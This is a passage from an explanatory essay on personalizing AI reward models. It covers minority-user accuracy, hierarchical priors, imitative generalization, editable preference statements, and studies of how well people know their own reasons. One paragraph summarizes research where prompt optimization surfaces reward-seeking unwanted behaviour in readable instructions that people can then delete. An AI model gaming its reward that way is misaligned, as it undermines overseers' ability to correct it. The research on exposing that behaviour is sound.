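| P-RLHF, minority data weighted more | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

GPO predicted the choices of minority users in PersonalLLM with 34% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Its overall accuracy was still 80.6%, because these users made up only 15% of the total. Both GPO and VPL did worse for this minority than a single reward model did, so personalization doesn't protect unusual users by itself. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results for minority users to training on pooled data, where common preferences supply most of the signal.

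The paper's own method, PAFO, first trains a specialized reward model for each group. It then trains one combined model to match whichever specialized model suits each user, so the combined model can be used without knowing a user's group. PAFO outperformed P-RLHF for both groups on both datasets, although just giving the minority's data more weight achieved over half of the minority's gain. A model specialized for the minority reached 86.7% accuracy for that group on PersonalLLM, nearly 12 points above PAFO, but its accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5%.

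Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern among eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A single reward model did not work for this user, and a shared model with personal inputs only partly worked. A separate model for each user worked well, but separate models need a lot of data from each person. For new users with 30 to 300 comparisons, GPO performed nearly as well on average as separate models trained on the full data. Because GPO did so badly for the minority in Zhao and colleagues' tests, that average may hide large errors for people with unusual preferences.

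Fitting individuals closely can also make a reward model less safe and less accurate. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on individual users, its scores on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. A hierarchical prior could limit this, because its variance can differ between features. A developer could assume that people vary a lot in how much they like jokes but very little in whether they want correct drug doses. Iris's four ratings would then change the estimate for jokes quickly but barely affect the one for accuracy. Choosing these variances is partly a value judgment, because it determines which unusual preferences the chatbot will respect.

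### Who supplied the shared data

Borrowing from other people works best when they resemble the person being served. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that their preferences must vary along the shared dimensions that could change which answer a person should get, and that general demographic variety is not enough. LoRe could learn nothing about Iris from a thousand people from fifty countries who all like jokes, but it might learn something from a few dozen people from her own town if some of them disliked jokes.

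None of these studies measured whether the people who supplied the shared data represent those a chatbot would serve. The results on minority preferences all come from simulated users or assigned preference types, so they don't show how real people with unusual preferences would fare. Bose and colleagues did test real people, but they divided participants at random into earlier and new users, which made the two groups alike. A company might instead collect comparisons from paid workers in one country and then serve users worldwide.

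Researchers could use PRISM for a harder test by learning the shared reward functions from participants in some countries, fitting the weights for participants in others, and reporting accuracy according to how far each person's choices depart from the majority's. Only about four comparisons would be left to test each person, so researchers would have to average over groups of similar people, which would require another assumption about who counts as similar.

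## Letting people state or correct the prior

Iris could tell the chatbot that she dislikes jokes, and that one sentence could correct a prior borrowed from other users faster than her ratings did. People can also tell a sensible explanation of someone else's choice from a silly one, and that knowledge could serve as a prior.

### A description that people can judge

In *Learning the prior* (2020), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the prior that neural networks use by default. That prior depends on details of training, such as whether the method favours small weights, and is nothing like what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data. Such a person could then label new cases, but nobody can study billions of examples. Christiano suggested having a machine search for a few pages of background material that could replace the data.

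Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) explains the idea with photos of dogs. In one set, which has correct breed labels, every husky is standing on snow. In a second, unlabelled set, some huskies are standing on grass. The available labellers know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. A network trained on the first set may learn that a photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky, since this rule fits the data as well as the right one. People would reject this rule even if they had never seen a husky.

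Imitative generalization searches for the text z with the highest score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ over labelled photos of log P(label | photo, z)

The text z might describe each dog breed, saying for example that huskies are large and fluffy and resemble wolves. P(z) is how plausible people find the text. P(label | photo, z) is how probable they would consider a photo's label if they assumed the text was true. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with people supplying both the prior and the likelihood.

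People can't check every candidate text against every photo, so one model learns to imitate how plausible they find a text, and another learns to imitate how they would label a photo using a given text. As the search reaches unfamiliar texts, people judge some of those too, and both models train on the new judgements. People then use the winning text to label a sample of the new photos, and a final model learns to imitate those labels. Each model works only on the kind of material it saw in training, because people handle the shift from snow to grass, where an ordinary network might fail.

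Suppose the wolf description and the snow rule fit the labelled photos equally well, but people find the wolf description 1,000 times more plausible. Its score is then log 1,000, or 6.9, higher. An implausible description can still score higher if the evidence for it is strong enough. Ten photos that each favoured it by a factor of two would outweigh odds of 1,000 to 1 against it.

Barnes admits that for dogs it would be easier to give the labellers a breed guide. The method is meant for subjects with no guide and patterns too complicated for anyone to work out from a few examples. It is also a stricter test than asking a network to explain itself, because an explanation may have nothing to do with how the network reached its answer. People have to label photos using the text, so a text that leaves out something important gets a low score.

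### When the description is too long to read

A short text can describe dog breeds, but Barnes expects that a text recording everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long. It is even less clear how anyone would put a network's knowledge of protein folding into words. Barnes hopes nobody would have to read the whole text. To label one photo, a person needs only the passages about similar dogs, and AI assistants could find those passages or debate what they imply. This requires assistants that people can already trust.

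Judging the plausibility of the whole text is harder, because it depends on every claim. If a text makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is about 1 in 23,000. Real claims depend on one another, and checking them two at a time can miss contradictions. For example, any two of the claims "Ann is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Cat" and "Cat is taller than Ann" can be true together, but not all three.

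Barnes plans to ask people only which of two texts is more plausible, not for a probability. That makes the task much easier when the texts differ by a sentence, but people could still miss a contradiction between distant passages. Using this method also arguably loses little in principle, since people who came to think a network's prior was better than their own could adopt it.

A network with notes attached could replace some of the text. A note might say that one neuron detects dogs' ears and another detects huskies. Someone who couldn't see the photo could then label it from the list of active detectors, without pages of instructions about pixels. The notes might be wrong. For example, calling a snow detector a husky detector would fit the training photos perfectly. Barnes relies on people to catch this error using their prior, because they would find a husky detector that ignores ears,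 tail and fur implausible.

The search is also difficult, because gradient descent can't improve text the way it improves a network's weights. Barnes describes imitative generalization as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. In later comments on the original post, Christiano wrote that he expected the description would need to be about as large as the network it was competing with.

A related but more modest approach already works. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026) describes a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions, keeping the versions that earn the most reward. Any strategy the method finds has to appear in the instructions, usually in plain English. A summary from MATS, a research and education programme, reports that deleting the lines about unwanted behaviour improved the model's conduct and kept its legitimate gains.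 People apply their views about what is reasonable only at the end, when they decide which lines to delete.

### Turning choices into ten editable statements

A description of one person's preferences can be much shorter than a description of the world. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a person's preferences with ten named weights. In one of its examples, a student chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student liked the small classes or the focus on liberal arts, and never consider that the reason might be Brown's earlier place in the alphabet. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no such bias toward plausible explanations, and when it represents each option by 4,096 numbers, 20 choices leave its weights almost entirely undetermined.

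Language models can usually give sensible reasons for a choice when asked. The researchers therefore showed a model 100 pairs of options, such as two films, and asked for five reasons to choose each option. The model condensed the 1,000 reasons into named dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends. For films, these included emotional depth, action intensity and humour.

The language model then compared pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned those comparisons into scores. Finally, for each dimension, a regression found the direction in the 4,096 numbers that best predicted the scores. The learner now describes any pair of options only by how much they differ along these ten directions. This structural assumption leaves only ten weights to learn.

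After each choice, the participant sees statements about the three dimensions on which the options differ most. Someone who picked a quiet drama over a war film might read "You aren't into action intensity." In one version of the experiment, participants affirm or remove each statement. In another, they can change its level, which for films runs from "prefer to skip" to "love".

Each level stands for a number, with the middle level at zero. A removed statement counts as zero. The average for each dimension, over the trials in which it appeared, becomes the centre of a Gaussian prior, after a rescaling that makes the ten averages as large overall as the weights inferred from choices alone. The learner then minimizes:

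−Σ over choices of log σ(θ · u) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

θ is the list of ten weights, and u is the chosen option's position on the ten dimensions minus the rejected option's. σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the first term measures how badly the weights fit the choices. The second is an ordinary L2 penalty. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄, the rescaled averages from the participant's feedback, with a strength set by μ. Together, the two penalties act as a single Gaussian prior centred on μ/(λ + μ) × θ̄. The live dilemma experiment used μ = 2 and λ = 0.01, which puts the centre 99.5% of the way from zero to θ̄.

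An edit can make a large difference in the length-and-accuracy example. Suppose that, with these settings, a rater makes the same 20 picks of the longer, more accurate answer. After each pick, the learner suggests that the rater values length and accuracy equally.

| Rater's response | Centre of prior (length, accuracy) | Fitted weights (length, accuracy) | Chance that a longer, less accurate answer wins |
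|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms both | 3.2, 3.2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 50% |
| Removes length | 0, 4.5 | 0.1, 4.6 | 1% |
| Removes accuracy | 4.5, 0 | 4.6, 0.1 | 99% |

Since the picks can't divide the credit, the edits do, and a mistaken edit is just as powerful as a correct one.

When the rater removes length, the rescaling raises the centre for accuracy from 3.2 to 4.5, although the rater said nothing new about accuracy. If a participant removed everything except one mild "like", the prior would put its full strength on that dimension.

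### What the dimensions added and what the edits added

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments. In one, 450 people decided which of two responses to a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices. The researchers randomly assigned participants to make only these choices, to also affirm or remove statements, or to also choose levels. They measured accuracy by fitting the model to all but one of a person's choices and predicting the one left out.

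Each condition compared two models. For participants who only made choices, one model used the ten named dimensions and the other used ten random directions in the same 4,096 numbers. For the other participants, both models used the named dimensions, but only one used the feedback. The table shows the gain in percentage points. "Tuned" means the researchers chose settings such as μ using other participants' data, and "live" means they kept the settings that ran during the experiment.

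| Gain in accuracy | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, over random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Affirming or removing, over dimensions alone | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Choosing levels, over dimensions alone | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The dimensions helped more than the edits in both experiments. However, random directions are a weak baseline. Ten of them capture on average 10/4,096 of the variation between options, or about 0.2%, while the named dimensions captured about 15%. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which options vary most, is a stronger baseline. The named dimensions predicted dilemma choices better than ten principal components did, and film choices about equally well. For films, then, the language model's main contribution was to make the dimensions readable.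 Neither baseline is an ordinary preference model that uses all 4,096 numbers with an L2 penalty, so the gain over standard practice is unclear.

The edits gave smaller and less consistent gains. With the live settings, only affirming and removing statements about dilemmas produced a statistically significant improvement. Tuning μ helped in three of the four cases, and the best values were usually smaller than the live ones, so the live version had given the feedback too much weight. Feedback helped most after the first few choices and less as choices accumulated.

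Even the gains in the table may not come entirely from what participants said. The suggested levels are calculated from each participant's own choices, so someone who affirms every statement adds no information. The prior still changes the fit, because it counts those choices a second time. To isolate the value of the edits, researchers would need to compare against a model that uses the suggested levels without anyone's answers. Double counting might also explain why affirming and removing statements worked better for dilemmas than choosing levels, even though choosing levels lets people say more. Judging by the reported effect sizes, that difference could also be due to chance.

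Simulated participants gained more from feedback than real ones. With the live settings, choosing levels improved predictions on dilemmas by 5.7 points for simulated participants and 1.1 points for real ones. The simulated participants made occasional random slips when reporting their preferences, but the researchers suggest that real people may also systematically overstate or understate particular dimensions, which averaging over trials can't correct.

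Participants liked the edited models more than their accuracy justified. In both experiments, and for both kinds of feedback, they preferred the summaries of themselves that included their feedback and rated those models' predictions as more accurate. Affirming and removing statements about films didn't improve accuracy, but participants still favoured the resulting summaries by about one point on a six-point scale. They may have recognized statements they had approved a few minutes earlier. A user's satisfaction with a preference profile is therefore weak evidence that the profile is right.

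### Who chooses what can be edited

Wojtowicz and colleagues present the method as a step towards human agency, because people can read and change what the model infers about them. But a language model chose the dimensions. The ten for moral dilemmas were moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and preference for structure. None is about kindness, fairness or preventing harm. Someone who chose a response because it would spare a friend's feelings could remove the statement that they value informality, but could not give their real reason. For films, no dimension covers the director or the cast, although the film descriptions given to the model listed both.

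The process also favours some dimensions for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. The language model proposed more than ten, and the researchers kept the ten on which the available options varied most, so a concern that matters greatly to people but varies little between the options could drop out. Participants also did five practice trials with their answers marked right or wrong, which taught them to apply the dimensions as the model did. The researchers acknowledge that the dimensions may carry the language model's biases, and they didn't check them against an independent list. Reward models built on different language models favour different values, so another model might well have proposed different dimensions.

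The dimensions capture 15.1% of the variation between responses to dilemmas and 14.6% of the variation between films. These figures are less worrying than they look, because much of the variation in a text's 4,096 numbers concerns wording and other things that few people care about. Ten principal components capture more of the variation, about 26% and 31%, but predicted choices no better. More worryingly, 15 dimensions captured only 6.2% of the variation between chatbot responses, about a seventh of what 15 principal components would. The researchers also ran no experiment with people using these responses, so the method is least tested on the options that chatbot reward models have to score.

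The wording of the statements matters too. The low end of moral integrity is described as compromising one's ethics for convenience or gain, and the high end as honesty and consistency. Few people would want to affirm that they "downplay" integrity. Suppose integrity plays no part in Nora's choices, and the statement appears eight times, four times suggesting that she prioritizes integrity (+1) and four times that she downplays it (−1). If she affirms all eight, the average is correctly zero. If she keeps the four flattering statements and removes the others, the average over all eight is 0.5.

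Affirming and removing nevertheless gave its largest gain on moral dilemmas, where people should be most tempted to flatter themselves. This is only weak evidence against the worry, because if most people say they value integrity and most also choose the response that looks more honest, a flattering prior would predict the average person's choices well but still misdescribe people like Nora.

### How well people know their own reasons

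Asking people to affirm a statement is useful only if they notice when it is wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare chatbot answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The page instead showed the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

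The same happens with moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements, then secretly reversed two of the statements before discussing the ratings with them. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and many argued for it. Even when they had completely agreed or disagreed with the original statement, they missed almost a third of the reversals. Accepting a wrong description may also change what a person wants. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people came to like an option more after it was swapped in for their choice.

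These studies deceived participants and hid the evidence that would have exposed the deception. In the weights-to-words experiments, the statements appeared beneath the options, so participants could check them. However, the page in Wu's study misreported which answer someone chose. A weights-to-words statement may be wrong only about the reason for a choice, and nothing on the screen would contradict it.

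People do better when they report their reasons themselves. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, such as a home's size or a film's plot quality. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared the stated weights with those that best explained the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

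Participants drew on more than common sense about what people like. Observers who saw the same choices, and were paid more for more accurate answers, described the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices. For films, the participants' own reports explained five times as much of the variation as the observers' did. But participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no measured trait reliably predicted who would be accurate. Using a single value of μ for everyone therefore relies too much on some people's reports and too little on others'.

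Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, found weaker self-knowledge in choices between hypothetical schools. Across four studies, the correlation between stated and inferred weights averaged 0.34 to 0.54. In the first study it was 0.52, compared with 0.79 for simulated people who knew their weights perfectly. Parents of teenagers did no better than other participants. Stated and inferred weights implied different schools in 16% to 21% of choices.

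The two papers differ partly because they measured accuracy differently. Morris and colleagues checked whether each person knew how much each attribute mattered to them relative to the other attributes. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people with one another, checking whether those who reported giving an attribute more weight actually did, which is a harder test to pass when most people care about similar things. Morris and colleagues also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. The correlation for homes was still 0.75 or above when the participants who relied on a single attribute were excluded.

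Both papers compared stated reasons with choices people had already made. The evidence on later choices consists of the modest gain from edits in the weights-to-words experiments and the PRISM finding that people's requests for shorter answers carried over to their later ratings. Stated reasons therefore seem to be informative, especially about concrete attributes that people can name for themselves. They are less trustworthy when a person only has to approve someone else's wording.

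People may sometimes have no settled preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct answers on the spot, particularly about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If a rater has no settled view, an edit doesn't correct the model's inference, because the suggestion may have supplied the view.

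Wu suggests having people commit to explicit criteria before they choose. In a weights-to-words system, that would mean asking participants what matters to them before showing any suggestions, and letting them add their own dimensions. Researchers could also reverse the meaning of some statements and count how often people affirm them. This would directly measure how informative an affirmation is, and researchers could measure it separately for flattering and unflattering statements.

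### When words and choices disagree

Suppose Nora chooses cake again, sees the statement "You love cake," and removes it. She may be denying an obvious fact about herself, or she may be saying that she doesn't want a helper to treat her habit as a value. The learner should rely on her choices in the first case and on her edit in the second. The weight μ determines which one it relies on.

The researchers tuned μ to predict choices, which is a sensible way to measure whether feedback contains information. But it treats choices as the truth and any disagreement as an error in the feedback. If many people removed statements about habits they wanted to break, then kept those habits, their edits would predict their choices badly. Tuning would push μ towards zero, and the system would keep recommending cake. A larger μ would give more weight to Nora's wish, but also to flattering answers and to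 statements that people approved without much thought.

Choosing μ is therefore a normative assumption, and participants in these experiments couldn't edit it. Nora would have more control if she could mark an edit as either a correction to the model's description of her or an instruction about how to treat her. A correction should improve predictions of her choices, so researchers can test it against what she later chooses. An instruction should still apply when she acts against it, such as by reaching for the cake.
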